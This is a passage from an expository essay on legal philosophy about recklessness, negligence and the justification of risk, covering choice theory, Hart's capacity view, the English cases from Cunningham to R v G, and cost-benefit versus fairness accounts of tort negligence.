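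On this view every offence consists of taking an unjustified risk, so Alexander and Ferzan would replace the whole list of crimes with one, whose seriousness varies from case to case. They think the actor deserves the same whether or not the harm occurs. The crime is complete when the actor lets loose a risk and no longer has complete control over it, the moment Alexander, Ferzan and Morse describe in *The Locus of Culpability*. If Ada stands on the roof with the load half tilted and is certain that she can still pull it back, she has done nothing culpable yet. But if she thinks it might slip, she is already culpable for that smaller risk.

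### Three drivers on one street

Erin, Felix and Gita each drive down the same residential street at twice the speed limit, on different nights. Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian.

Erin correctly estimates that her driving creates a risk of 0.001 expected deaths. Her passenger is bleeding badly, and she believes that reaching the hospital five minutes sooner will raise his chance of survival by 20 percentage points, or 0.2 expected lives saved. She weighs the risk against this much larger benefit and deserves no blame.

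Felix makes the same estimate of the risk, but he is hurrying to see the start of a football match. A few minutes of football cannot justify a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing somebody, so he is culpable even if he sincerely believes otherwise.

Gita is also on her way to a match. She has misread a sign and is sure that the street is closed to pedestrians. As she sees it, the risk to others is zero, so even a weak reason is enough.

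Now suppose that Gita kills someone and Felix hits nobody. Under the Code, Gita could go to prison for longer than Felix, because negligent homicide carries a higher maximum than reckless endangerment. Alexander and Ferzan would reverse the order, because they think Felix deserves as much punishment as if he had killed someone and Gita deserves none.

On this view, Erin is blameless even if her passenger was pretending. Felix is just as culpable even if the police had cleared the street without telling him. Gita deserves no punishment even if she misread the sign because she was choosing music and gave it half a second, since she still estimated the risk as zero. Few people will easily accept that last result.

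### Why the inattentive deserve no punishment

The main argument for sparing Gita is about control. According to a review by the philosopher Walen, Alexander and Ferzan assume that normal people control their choices whatever their circumstances, but do not have the same control over the results. They think that noticing a danger is also outside our control, because once a danger has slipped someone's mind, nothing in that person's thinking gives a reason to look for it. Saying that the person ought to have noticed therefore demands something that was impossible at that moment.

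Alexander and Ferzan test this view on a case that most readers will count against it. Sam and Ruth, an ambitious couple, are running a bath for their small child when guests who could help their careers arrive. Both go downstairs to greet them. They know the child will be in grave danger if they don't come back, but rightly believe they have plenty of time. They become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget, and the child comes to harm. Alexander and Ferzan accept that Sam and Ruth deserve no punishment. The risk the couple knowingly took by going downstairs for a moment was perhaps no greater than the risk of leaving a child with a sitter.

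Earlier choices can still be culpable. A man driving home notices his brakes are soft and knows he will probably forget by morning unless he writes himself a note. If he decides not to write one, he is culpable for that decision, even if he remembers the next day. The same is true of getting drunk. Three men with car keys drink themselves into a stupor in a pub. One passes out before he finds his car, another drives home dangerously but hits nobody, and the third kills the occupants of another car. If none of them sees any danger once he is drunk, all three are equally culpable for getting drunk while they had their keys.

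Hurd carries the argument into tort law in *The Innocence of Negligence* (2016). She considers five ways of finding fault in someone who caused harm without noticing the danger, which in Cora's case would run as follows:

- Cora deliberately broke a safety rule, such as a rule against tipping rubble without a barrier, even if she did not see the point of it.
- She made an earlier choice that she knew would make her inattentive, such as working after a sleepless night.
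- She was capable of noticing the danger and did not use that capacity.
- She has poor skills, perception or self-control, and is either to blame for these or could have kept them from causing harm.
- She has a flaw of character, such as selfishness, that explains why she did not notice.

Hurd rejects all five as a basis for blaming people who don't realize they are imposing a risk. She concludes that negligence liability is "just another species of strict liability". In her view, tort law should then either start requiring real culpability or needs a moral reason for shifting losses to innocent people who caused them.

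Hurd's argument does not cover the many people who noticed the risk and were still negligent in tort. The label "strict liability" also obscures the fact that a careless driver is liable in negligence, while one who took reasonable care normally is not. A tort lawyer could agree that Cora deserves no blame and still say that she acted wrongly, and that this is a better reason for making her pay damages than the fact that she caused the death. But anyone who defends the system on the ground that it makes blameworthy people pay has to find a fault in Cora that survives Hurd's objections.

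### What a lapse proves about a person

Manwaring (2025), in *Inferring Culpability from Negligence*, calls the principle that courts should not convict people who are not culpable the culpability constraint. Many criminal lawyers who reject choice theory still accept this constraint. Choice theorists think awareness of the risk makes a person culpable, so they would satisfy the constraint directly by requiring the prosecution to prove awareness.

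The legal theorist Andrew Simester accepts the constraint but defends a limited use of negligence in criminal law. He holds that people are culpable when their response to reasons reflects a moral vice, and that every grade of fault is only evidence of that. Manwaring replies that negligence is poor evidence, because proving it shows what a reasonable person would have noticed but not why the defendant failed to notice it. If alarms sound during an operation and the surgeon does not react as a reasonable surgeon would, this suggests that something was wrong with the surgeon's attention or concern. But if the surgeon is deaf and the hospital provided no other warning, the failure to react does not suggest either fault.

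Forgetting is also weak evidence of not caring enough, even when a parent forgets a child. Forgetful people are themselves the most common victims of their forgetfulness, and nobody infers from a missed medical appointment that the patient doesn't care about living. Manwaring mentions Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet cosmonaut in training, who absent-mindedly threw an alcohol wipe onto a hot plate in an oxygen-rich chamber and died in the fire.

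A dangerous mistake can be weak evidence that the person who made it did not care. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 parent in 20 is callous, and that callous parents are three times as likely as caring ones to make a certain dangerous mistake. Only about 1 in 7 of the parents who make it will be callous. A court that convicted all of them on the assumption that they did not care would be wrong about most of them.

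Simester would normally require gross negligence, partly to make the inference safer. Manwaring answers that this requirement only adds more evidence of the same unreliable kind. That may be too sweeping, because caring people might hardly ever miss a more obvious danger. But this depends on the mistake, since devoted parents sometimes leave a child in a hot car, which is a gross lapse. Manwaring's argument should also trouble people who think some lapses are blameworthy, since they need courts to be able to tell which ones.

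Berman, in *Negligence and Culpability*, seeks a middle position by distinguishing being open to blame from deserving to suffer. He argues that a negligent person can be open to blame without deserving to suffer. On his account, the state may punish such people, but much less severely than those who deserve to suffer. It could then convict Gita, though a long prison sentence would be hard to defend. Alexander and Ferzan reject his distinction because they hold that a person who does not deserve punishment is not a proper target of it.

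### Reasons that do not fit on one scale

Simons doubts that believed risks and reasons can fully replace the four grades. He imagines Kim and Larry, who both want to kill him. Larry shoots from point-blank range, believing he has a 99% chance of success. Kim fires a single bullet from across the room to make the killing more of a challenge, believing she has a 30% chance. If punishment were proportional to the believed risk, Kim would deserve less than a third of Larry's punishment. Simons thinks her intention to kill matters far more than the difference in the odds, which is also the Code's position.

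Another of his examples, borrowed from Leo Katz, concerns a driver rushing sick passengers to hospital. In one version, the driver knowingly runs over and kills a pedestrian to save five passengers. In the other, the driver takes a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. The ratio of expected lives saved to expected deaths is five to one in both, yet the first seems much harder to justify. If so, knowingly killing someone differs from risking their death in kind, not only in probability.

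Alexander and Ferzan suggest that legislatures fix weights for different interests and kinds of reasons, and that judges use a table for sentencing, so that the jury would not have to make every comparison. Simons predicts that these aids would end up resembling the present criminal codes, with one entry for people who shoot to kill and another for people who fire into the air. That undermines their promise of simplicity more than their theory. The cases of Kim and Katz's driver are a more serious problem, because no choice of weights will help if the formula simply multiplies each harm by its probability.

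### Dangers that people only half notice

Few people think "there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone" as they drive through a red light. If the view that only conscious risk-taking is blameworthy required a thought like that, it would excuse nearly everyone. In *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), Ferzan discusses people who know that their conduct is "dangerous" or "bad" but do not think through why. She argues that they deserve punishment because they chose to do something dangerous, but warns that the law may wrongly treat them as fully reckless.

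The 2009 book counts such people as reckless if the details of the danger were "preconscious", meaning that they would have come to mind after a moment's thought. Simons tests this on two drivers. Red runs a red light with a vague sense that it is dangerous. Green looks away from the road for a couple of seconds to change a CD. Both would recognise the danger at once if they stopped to think. Alexander and Ferzan can answer that Red, unlike Green, did think "this is dangerous", that she must have meant something by it, and that her choice included whatever she meant.

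But Red might only have thought "I shouldn't do this", because running a light is against the rules, and Green might have felt the same unease about the CD. The difference between Ben and Cora would be just as small if Cora had felt, as she tipped the rubble, that she was forgetting something. She had walked through the alley herself, and with a moment's thought she would have remembered what it was.

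Sentencing is harder still, because the amount of punishment Red deserves depends on what she would honestly have said if someone had asked her why running the light was dangerous. She deserves a severe sentence if hitting a pedestrian was at the back of her mind, and a light one if it was only denting a parked car. There may be no fact about which she had in mind. The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose Red believes she has a 10% chance of hitting someone, and that anyone she hits has a 20% chance of serious injury. The chance of serious injury is then 2%, but a person who is bad at arithmetic might add the figures and get 30%. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that only Red's final estimate matters, however she reached it, but Simons points out that she may never have reached one.

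Lawford-Smith adds that defendants would have a strong incentive to say they thought the risk was tiny, and that courts could seldom prove otherwise. People would also have an incentive to convince themselves of this before acting. The theory allows some punishment of people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant, but someone who has come to believe that the risk is tiny has the same excuse as Gita.

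### People who do not care enough to notice

Simons objects most strongly to how the theory treats the couple with the bath. Suppose that Sam and Ruth remember the child while they are talking to their guests, but assure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream. Their belief is absurd, and they hold it because they want to go on socialising. Under the theory they still deserve no blame, since they believe that the child is safe. But if they put the chance of drowning at 1 in 1,000 and think the party is worth it, they are culpable, because under the theory their own opinion about what justifies a risk is irrelevant.

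Simons sees the same selfish priorities in both versions and in the original, where the couple forget. He asks why those priorities should count against Sam and Ruth when they distort a judgment about what matters, but not when they distort a belief about the facts. Alexander and Ferzan also reject the "reasonable person" as an arbitrary standard for what someone should have noticed, arguing that such a person must know either everything or only what the actor knows. Yet they rely on the same figure to decide whether a risk was worth taking. For Simons, the reasonable person has the actor's beliefs and the attention, reasoning and self-control we can fairly expect of someone in that position.

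Alexander and Ferzan can reply that people's choices often don't match what they care about. In one of their examples, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe, whom she loves, and kills him. Her affection does not excuse her, because she chose to pull the trigger. By the same reasoning, Sam and Ruth's lack of concern should not condemn them if they never chose to endanger the child. Simons agrees that the law must look at what people do and choose as well as at their attitudes, but he thinks that being able to bring a known fact to mind, or to draw an easy inference from it, can be enough for blame. Alexander and Ferzan admit that they cannot fully defend treating mistakes about facts differently from mistakes about justification. They write that they can "do no more than merely assert" this distinction, and that most of our practices of blame and punishment presuppose it.

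## The view that failing to notice a risk can be blameworthy

Alexander and Ferzan would never punish a failure to notice a risk, however outrageous. People are less forgiving in everyday life. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* quotes an exchange that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined about a broken vase. One person pleads "I just didn't think", and the other answers "But you should have thought." Hart agreed with the second speaker, and his essays in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) contain the best-known argument that people like Cora can deserve blame.

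### Capacity and fair opportunity

Hart argued that we hold people responsible for harm they do knowingly because they were capable of obeying the law and had a fair opportunity to do so. We excuse a driver who has a sudden seizure because she could not have kept to her lane. But many people who fail to notice a risk could have noticed it, and Hart saw no general reason to excuse them.

Hart would have a court ask whether the defendant neglected precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether this defendant was capable of taking them. A reasonable builder would have looked over the edge of the roof. Cora, an ordinary adult, could have done the same, so she is to blame. If an undiagnosed head injury had left her unable to keep two things in mind at once, Hart would excuse her.

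Choice theorists object that nothing in Cora's thinking prompted her to look. But she knew she was on a roof with a load of rubble, and builders learn to treat that as a cue to look down. Drivers check their mirrors in the same way, without first suspecting that a car is there. This reply works less well for Sam and Ruth, because chatting to guests isn't a cue to check a bath.

It is also hard to say what "could have noticed" means. Cora did not notice in the state of mind she was in, so saying that she could have must mean she would have noticed if something about her had been different. The legal philosophers Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd argue that the blame then depends entirely on what that something is. If Cora would have noticed had she cared more, her fault is that she didn't care enough, but if she would have had to be cleverer, it is hard to see any fault. They conclude, in a line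 that Simons quotes, that "there can be no culpability of unexercised capacity".

Simons thinks they go too far. He agrees that failing to use a capacity is not always blameworthy, and points out that Hart also required the failure to be unreasonable. But he thinks blame requires the capacity as well as some further fault, because it makes no sense to say that people ought to have noticed what they were unable to notice.

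### Where the fault might lie

That further fault could be an earlier choice, such as the decision to get drunk while carrying car keys. Even choice theorists blame people for such choices, but many lapses don't result from one. Cora may have slept well, drunk nothing and had no reason to expect that her mind would wander.

Failing to notice a risk could also be a failure of vigilance. Simons describes a driver in traffic who spends five seconds hunting for the best song on the radio. He says we should be grateful that Matisse and Coltrane were absorbed in their own concerns, but such absorption becomes a fault when people are doing something they know needs their attention. A babysitter is to blame for not watching the baby only if she knows she is in charge of it. So people who overlook a danger deserve blame only if they knew facts that should have put them on their guard.

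A worse fault is culpable indifference, which means failing to notice a danger because one doesn't care enough about the people it threatens. Simons's example is a man so intent on his own pleasure that he pays no attention to whether a woman consents to his advances. The man never consciously disregards a risk that she does not consent, but his reason for not noticing it is itself a serious wrong. Simons excludes people who are "trying to get it right" and fail only through lack of skill or judgment. He cites Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* as another work that treats indifference as a distinct kind of fault.

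We can test for indifference by asking what the person would have noticed if something they valued had been at stake. Yaffe, in *Intoxication, Recklessness and Negligence*, observes that a doting parent at a playground is much more aware that his own child might fall than that other children might. If Cora would have looked over the edge had her own van been parked in the alley, her failure to look suggests that strangers mattered too little to her. If she would not have looked even then, she was probably just absent-minded. Manwaring thinks a lapse is poor evidence of character because courts can seldom find out which is true.

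### Moore and Hurd's eight kinds of case

Moore once thought that negligence might deserve no moral blame, and that only the useful effects of liability could justify imposing it. By 1997 he had accepted Hart's view that negligence deserves a little blame. The title of his 2011 paper with Hurd, *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, refers to four flaws that can explain why someone failed to notice a danger.

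According to Simons, most of the article is sceptical about punishing people for such flaws. Moore and Hurd ask, for instance, why the law should wait for a selfish person to endanger somebody if selfishness is the real fault. Simons replies that the same question arises about intention, since the law does not punish someone who has decided to kill but has not acted on that decision. In both cases, respect for freedom and fear of an overbearing state are reasons to wait for an act.

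The article nevertheless ends with eight kinds of case in which criminal punishment for negligence is sometimes justified. Moore and Hurd call them "an archipelago of islands", because no single principle connects them:

- The person was fully aware of the risk, but it was not unreasonable enough to count as reckless.
- The person had a dim suspicion of danger.
- The person knew of the risk but did not have it in mind at the time.
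- The person knew that this sort of conduct was dangerous but did not see that this was an instance of it.
- A flaw of character caused the lapse, and the person had taken no precautions against it.
- A physical or psychological defect caused the lapse, again without precautions.
- The person had noticed the risk at an earlier time.
- The person deliberately broke a known safety rule meant to prevent such harm.

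This concession is smaller than it first seems, because in six of the eight the person had some awareness of the danger, at the time or earlier, or chose to break a safety rule. Cora would probably fall under the third, because she had walked through the alley herself. Gita, who was sure that the street was closed to pedestrians, would fall under the last, because she was driving at twice the speed limit. In later work on tort, Hurd rejects even this last ground for blame.

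Simons welcomes the variety but doubts the argument about rules. Moore and Hurd say that someone who knowingly breaks the rule against pointing a gun at people "almost knows" that he is endangering them. Simons gives the example of an armed robber who accidentally drops a loaded gun, killing his accomplice. Since the robber knowingly broke the rule against robbery, Simons asks why he should not, by the same reasoning, count as having intended to kill.

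Moore and Hurd also hold that reckless people must depart further from reasonable care than criminally negligent ones. Simons answers with a counterexample involving two drivers. Delbert speeds through a junction, knowingly creating a 1-in-1,000 risk of injuring a pedestrian. Elbert, a beginner, changes lanes without checking his mirrors and unknowingly creates a 1-in-3 risk of injuring another driver. Elbert's driving is much more dangerous and further from reasonable care, but under the Model Penal Code, Delbert would be reckless and Elbert only negligent, because only Delbert was aware of the risk he created.

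The hardest case for everyone is a loving parent who forgets a small child in a hot car. The parent need not be selfish or stupid, and has broken no well-known rule. Simons suggests a rule that parents should always check the back seat, but concedes that few people know or follow it. Many people still blame the parent. Hart could say that the parent was able to remember, but to find the forgetting unreasonable he would need to identify a fault, and nobody has clearly done so. The parent may deserve no blame, and people may think otherwise because the result is so terrible.

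### Four English fires and a gas meter

English courts first required awareness of the risk, then dropped the requirement, and finally restored it. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), summarised in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 Interactive key cases*, a man stole a gas meter from a cellar and fractured a pipe, and someone inhaled a lot of the escaping gas. The prosecution had to prove that he had acted "maliciously", and the trial judge told the jury that this meant "wickedly". The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that malice meant either intending that kind of harm or foreseeing that it might happen and going ahead. Stealing the meter was wicked, but it didn't prove that he had foreseen the danger from the gas.

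In *R v Caldwell*, decided in 1981, a man with a grievance against a hotel's owner got very drunk one night and set fire to the building while about ten guests were staying there. Someone discovered the fire before it did serious damage. Caldwell said it had never crossed his mind that anybody might be in danger.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, could have relied on an existing rule that getting drunk is no excuse for failing to see a risk. Lord Diplock went further and held that a person is reckless if they create an obvious risk and either recognise it and carry on or give no thought to whether it exists. He did not think the thoughtless person was less blameworthy than the one who recognised the risk. Seneviratne explains in *Carry on Caldwell* that his wording also covered sober people.

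The definition did not cover people who considered the risk and wrongly decided that there was none. Under that test, Sam and Ruth would be reckless if they forgot the child in the bath, but not if they absurdly assured each other that they would hear a splash.

The *Caldwell* test was also harsh on people who could not have seen the danger. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl of below-average intelligence poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and set it alight. The lower court found that she would not have understood the risk however hard she thought about it, and dismissed the case. A higher court reluctantly reversed that decision, because under *Caldwell* the risk only had to be obvious to an ordinary, prudent person. In a later case, a trial judge refused to hear a psychologist's evidence about what a 15-year-old could have foreseen when he set fire to a barn in which two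 friends were sleeping. Seneviratne cites the criticism that such defendants never had a fair opportunity to obey the law, which is Hart's point.

The House of Lords finally changed the test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12, while camping out overnight, lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a large plastic bin and left, expecting the papers to burn out on the concrete. The fire spread to the shop and surrounding buildings, causing about £1 million of damage. The judge told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age. The jury convicted them, and they received a one-year supervision order.

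The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* summarises the Lords' reasons for allowing the boys' appeal. The Lords reasoned that people who genuinely fail to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. They thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict anyone, least of all a child, because of what someone else would have foreseen. Under the new test, people are reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will happen and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances they know of. The Lords kept an exception for people who had made themselves drunk.

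The boys' case is a strong argument against *Caldwell*, but a weaker one for requiring awareness. Holding children to a standard they might have been unable to meet was unfair, but courts would have avoided that unfairness by asking Hart's question about individual capacity. The lower court in *Elliott v C* had already tried to read *Caldwell* that way. The Lords rejected special exceptions for youth and similar disabilities because they expected such exceptions to lead to further arbitrary distinctions.

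Requiring awareness of a risk also protects capable adults who never stop to think. A sober man of ordinary intelligence might burn down a hotel in a rage and give no thought to the guests. A jury may refuse to believe that. But if it does believe him, he was not reckless about the guests' lives, even though Lord Diplock's reason for blaming him still applies.

*Caldwell* had never applied to most violent offences, and the House of Lords' *R v Savage* (1991) shows that a conviction for one can depend on whether the defendant noticed the risk. One defendant had injured his baby son's legs and arm, and said he hadn't realised that his way of handling the child would hurt him. The trial judge asked the jury whether the father "should have foreseen" some harm. The Court of Appeal thought there was little doubt that he should have, but it quashed four convictions because the question was whether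 he actually had foreseen it.

English law still punishes some people who overlook a risk, through dangerous driving and manslaughter by gross negligence. It could also put them in a separate grade of blame. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* discusses a proposal to call people "heedless" if they give no thought to a risk that would be obvious to any reasonable person, which would let courts punish them less than people who knew of the risk. But this definition is *Caldwell*'s idea under a new name, and the girl in the shed would still be guilty unless courts also asked what she was capable of noticing.

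### Why Yaffe thinks awareness matters

Yaffe denies that awareness is important in itself. He thinks that what matters is how much weight a person gives to other people's interests, and that awareness is evidence of this. In a simplified form of his model, people choose a risky act only if

B − (a × s × R) > 0

B is the benefit they expect for themselves, and R is their estimate of the expected harm to others. The variable a runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully they attend to that harm. The variable s measures how much they care about others, with 1 meaning as much as they care about themselves.

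Suppose again that tipping the rubble saves Ben $50 worth of effort and that he puts the expected harm at $100,000. He is fully aware of the danger, so a is 1. Since he went ahead, s must be below 0.0005, which means he gives a stranger's interests less than a two-thousandth of the weight he gives his own. For Cora, a is 0, so the inequality holds for any value of s, and we cannot tell from her decision alone how much she cares.

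Yaffe finds fault with Cora by adding that people who care about others tend to notice dangers to them. If nothing else explains her lapse, she probably cares less than she should, but we can't tell how much less. On this account, recklessness is worse than negligence because it proves a larger failure of concern. A negligent person could therefore be as callous as Ben, but a court would need other evidence to know it.

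### Drunkenness

A drunk passenger takes someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel, believing it is his. The Model Penal Code treats him as reckless if he would have seen the risk of a mistake when sober, just as it treats a passenger who realised the case might well belong to someone else and took it anyway.

Yaffe raises the worry that the law may count the drinking twice. Because the passenger chose to drink, courts compare him with a sober person and find him negligent, then treat him as reckless for the same reason. Yaffe answers that the two steps rely on different evidence. Someone who gets drunk despite knowing what harm might follow shows by that decision that he cares less about others than most people do. His later failure to notice the risk shows a greater lack of concern than the same failure would in an ordinary negligent person, and he may be as uncaring as some reckless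 people.

This argument defends the Code's rule only if the drinker was aware of the harms he might later risk and getting drunk was at least somewhat unreasonable. Someone who gets drunk alone in front of the television, expecting to pass out, should not count as reckless if a friend visits unexpectedly and he serves the friend poison, believing it is vodka. The rule also covers someone who carelessly swallows unlabelled pills at a party, perhaps thinking they are sweets, which Yaffe thinks is unjust.

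Other conditions concern the effects of alcohol. Some people may care more about others when drunk. If alcohol left the defendant unable to notice a danger however much he cared, his failure to notice it doesn't show how much he cared about others. Finally, the harm must be close enough to what he foresaw when he started drinking.

Yaffe believes that most prosecutions would meet these conditions. But he shows only that drunk defendants can be as bad as *some* reckless people, perhaps only the least bad of them. That may justify convicting drunk defendants of the same crime, but not giving them the same sentence as Ben.

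### Wilful ignorance

The law makes a similar substitution for people who arrange not to know something. In Yaffe's example, a driver is about to cross a border when someone puts a package in a secret compartment of his car, and he says, "Don't tell me what you just put in there!" If the package contains drugs, he is guilty of knowingly importing them, although he never knew what was in it. The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976).

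The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule, under which people count as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe that it isn't. A driver with that awareness is usually reckless already, so the rule matters mainly for crimes that require knowledge. By Yaffe's reasoning, treating such awareness as knowledge is often a small step. If the driver thinks there is an 80% chance that the package contains drugs, his decision to drive on shows almost as little concern for others as it would if he were certain. Treating him as if he knew is much harder to justify if he thinks the chance is 5%.

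### Declining to run a test

Hana lets a flat with an old gas boiler. She thinks there is a 1-in-50 chance that it leaks carbon monoxide, and an even chance that a leak would kill her tenant. A technician would test it for $100. Hana doesn't book the test, because if the boiler failed it, she would have to spend $3,000 on a new one.

If a jury would call a 1-in-100 risk of death substantial, Hana is reckless in the same way as Ben. She doesn't know whether the boiler leaks, but Ben didn't know whether anyone was in the alley either. Her conduct is worse because a cheap test is available, so she has no good reason to run the risk. The rule on wilful ignorance does not apply, since 1 in 50 is far from a high probability. If it had never occurred to Hana that boilers can leak, she would be at most negligent.

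Hana's culpability is harder to grade if she tells herself that the danger is one in a million while knowing that she has never checked. Simons discusses a driver who accepts a dare to drive blindfolded for 100 yards at night on an apparently deserted road. She thinks her chance of injuring someone is one in a million, but realises that the blindfold has reduced her chance of seeing such a danger from 95% to zero. Simons finds it plausible that she is about as culpable as a speeding driver who believes he is taking a risk ten times as large, 1 in 100,000. Her low estimate counts for less because she gave up the means of finding out that it was wrong. By the same reasoning, Hana's refusal to test can make her more culpable than her estimate alone would suggest.

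Her refusal may also show that she doesn't believe her own figure. Yaffe distinguishes the probabilities that people report from those that guide what they do. Someone may say that two dark holes are equally likely to contain a biting spider, yet be twice as reluctant to reach into one. Suppose Hana would refuse even a free test that took none of her time, purely to avoid having to buy a new boiler. If she thought the chance of a leak was one in a million, the expected cost of taking the test would be less than a cent. A jury could reasonably infer that she thought a leak was much more likely than that, and find her reckless.

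## Whether benefits to some can justify risks to others

Ben saved himself a walk downstairs, and Hana saved the price of a boiler. Hardly anyone thinks such savings could justify a 1-in-100 chance of killing somebody. Companies often have better reasons for imposing risk. A carmaker that leaves out a part makes its cars cheaper for a million buyers and more dangerous for the few who crash. Whether the company is negligent, or reckless if its managers know of the danger, depends on whether the risk counts as "unreasonable" or "unjustifiable".

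Economists say that a risk is reasonable if its total benefits exceed its expected harm, no matter who benefits and who is harmed. Some of their critics think that one person's convenience can never outweigh another's life. Others accept some such trade-offs but would not decide them by comparing total benefits with total harms.

### What a total can hide

In *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, Simons (2008) discusses an example that Keating adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. During a live World Cup broadcast, a piece of equipment falls on a technician, and the only way to save his life is to interrupt the broadcast for thirty minutes. Suppose that each of a billion viewers would pay two cents not to miss those minutes. The interruption then costs $20 million, which is twice the value assumed for a life in the earlier example of Ben's alley, so simply comparing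 the two amounts would favour leaving the technician to die. Keating objects that the disappointment of viewers, however many there are, cannot add up to the loss of a life.

Weighing costs against benefits can also favour the rich. Posner concedes that his version of the economic theory implies that people may drive faster in a poor neighbourhood, because accidents cost less where the victims earn less. American transport regulators avoid this result by using one value for every life. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gave that value as $9.1 million. Economists derive such figures from wages. If workers each receive an extra $910 a year for jobs with a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $9.1 million a year, and on average one of them dies.

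Those workers are paid for the risk they run, but passers-by in Ben's alley get nothing. We can therefore learn from the figure how much a reduction in risk is worth to people, but not whether someone else may impose the risk on them for his own benefit.

### Risks that people impose on one another

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal philosopher George Fletcher proposed a standard that does not require adding up benefits and risks. He argued that victims should receive compensation if the injurer exposed them to a risk much greater than, and different in kind from, any they imposed on the injurer. Two motorists driving normally endanger each other about equally, so neither can claim compensation for harm from the ordinary risk. A pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no comparable danger to the aircraft, so the pilot should compensate them if it falls on them.

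On this view, Ben should pay because people walking through an alley impose no similar risk on him, and it doesn't matter how much he dislikes stairs. But Dev, who tipped his rubble to save thirty people, also imposed a one-sided risk. Fletcher could spare Dev only by finding an excuse, such as that the emergency left him no real choice. Most people would go further and say Dev did the right thing.

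Equal risks can also be unreasonable, as when every driver in a town has bad brakes and a $100 repair to each car would save many lives. But we accept that an ambulance endangers cyclists far more than they endanger it, because ambulances save lives. Fletcher's test is a plausible guide to who should pay for an accident, but not to which risks people should take.

### Safety before convenience

Arthur Ripstein, another legal philosopher, does consider what a risky activity is for. In *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999), he argues that the standard of care should protect everyone's freedom to act and everyone's security on equal terms. He would weigh how important an activity is to people in general, not how much a particular defendant gains from it. Otherwise my safety would depend on how badly you wanted to do something dangerous, and a company could endanger more people because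 its profits were larger.

Keating argues in *Negligent Wrongs* that physical safety should have priority because injury and illness damage the capacities people need to do anything else, whereas most benefits merely improve a life that is already going normally. He finds this priority throughout the law. People must not endanger strangers but generally have no duty to rescue them. Someone who pollutes a neighbour's water will probably have to pay, but someone who happens to purify it usually can't charge for the service. If harms and benefits were interchangeable, as they are in cost-benefit analysis, we would expect the law to treat these cases more alike.

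Keating also distinguishes rational people, who pursue their own aims efficiently, from reasonable people, who act in ways they can justify to those their actions affect. The broadcaster could not justify the technician's death to him by citing the viewers' enjoyment.

This argument is most persuasive when the benefit is trivial. It gives less guidance when precautions also harm people, as when a patient dies because the ambulance drove more slowly. Keating admits that his legal examples are not pure cases either, because rescue also raises the question of whether failing to act is as bad as acting.

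Spectators at a baseball stadium risk being hit by a ball but also see the game, while people on the street outside face only the risk. Simons, in *Exploring Nonconsequentialist Accounts of Negligence and Risky Tradeoffs*, asks whether the owner should spend more on netting to protect the people outside than a cost-benefit comparison would require. Someone who judges acts only by their total results has to say no. Ripstein or Keating could say yes, because the people outside get nothing in return for the danger.

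### Comparing people in pairs

Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, keeps the Hand formula but changes how it applies to groups. The usual version says that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B₁ + B₂ + … < P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + …

Each B is one person's share of the precaution's burden, and each P × L is one person's expected loss without it. Atiq would first compare the largest B with the largest P × L. If one is much larger, that is a strong reason to favour the person who bears it. If they are roughly equal, a court would set that pair aside and compare the next largest burden with the next largest loss. It would use the totals only if every pair were roughly equal.

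Atiq gives the example of a company that could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% chance of doing $10,000 of damage to the property of a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, so by the usual formula the company may leave the danger in place. But the precaution would cost each of its 100 shareholders only $10.01. He argues that if people didn't know whether they would be a shareholder or the resident, they would all choose the precaution.

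Comparing people in pairs can also excuse a defendant who would be negligent under the usual formula. An envelope maker might decline to spend $10,000 of her own money to spare 1,000,001 buyers a 1% chance of a paper cut, which would cost each victim $1. The total expected loss is one cent more than the cost of preventing it, so she is negligent under the usual formula. Atiq doubts that she did anything wrong, since no buyer stood to lose more than a dollar.

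That seems right for paper cuts, but not for deaths. Suppose 100 million people each face a 1-in-10-million chance of being killed, and one factory owner could remove the danger for $1 million. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person's expected loss is $1. Comparing the owner's $1 million with each person's loss separately strongly favours the owner, even though ten people will die on average.

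Atiq can avoid this result because he lets the gap that counts as "roughly equal" widen when the totals are far apart. Here they differ by $99 million, so a court could treat the owner's $1 million and each victim's $1 as a tie, but the totals would then decide the case. Comparing people in pairs works best as a check on the totals, in cases where a few people bear a large risk so that many others can each save a little.

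### What a ban on summing would forbid

Economists reply that rules against adding up small benefits would forbid things that nearly everyone accepts. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whose argument Simons discusses, points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save lives and mainly inconvenience drivers, yet few people think that we must have one. Norcross infers that enough small benefits can outweigh a death, and he accepts that it could even be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent enough headaches. Simons adds that it seems acceptable to sell tiny city cars, which are easy to park but unusually dangerous in a crash.

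Refusing to compare costs can also lead to more deaths. Viscusi takes an example from Stephen Breyer, a former US Supreme Court justice, of a regulation that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million per life. If the country could save lives in other ways for $9.1 million each, the same money would save nearly 11,000 people instead of 400.

These examples are a good argument against forbidding all trade-offs between safety and convenience, but they don't show that only total benefits and harms matter. The buyer of a tiny car chooses the risk and gets the benefit. Most people endangered by fast driving also use the roads, and each faces only a small risk. The technician was already dying and would have gained nothing from the broadcast. So a person can accept fast roads and small cars and still think that the broadcaster must stop the transmission.

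### Amy and Beatrice

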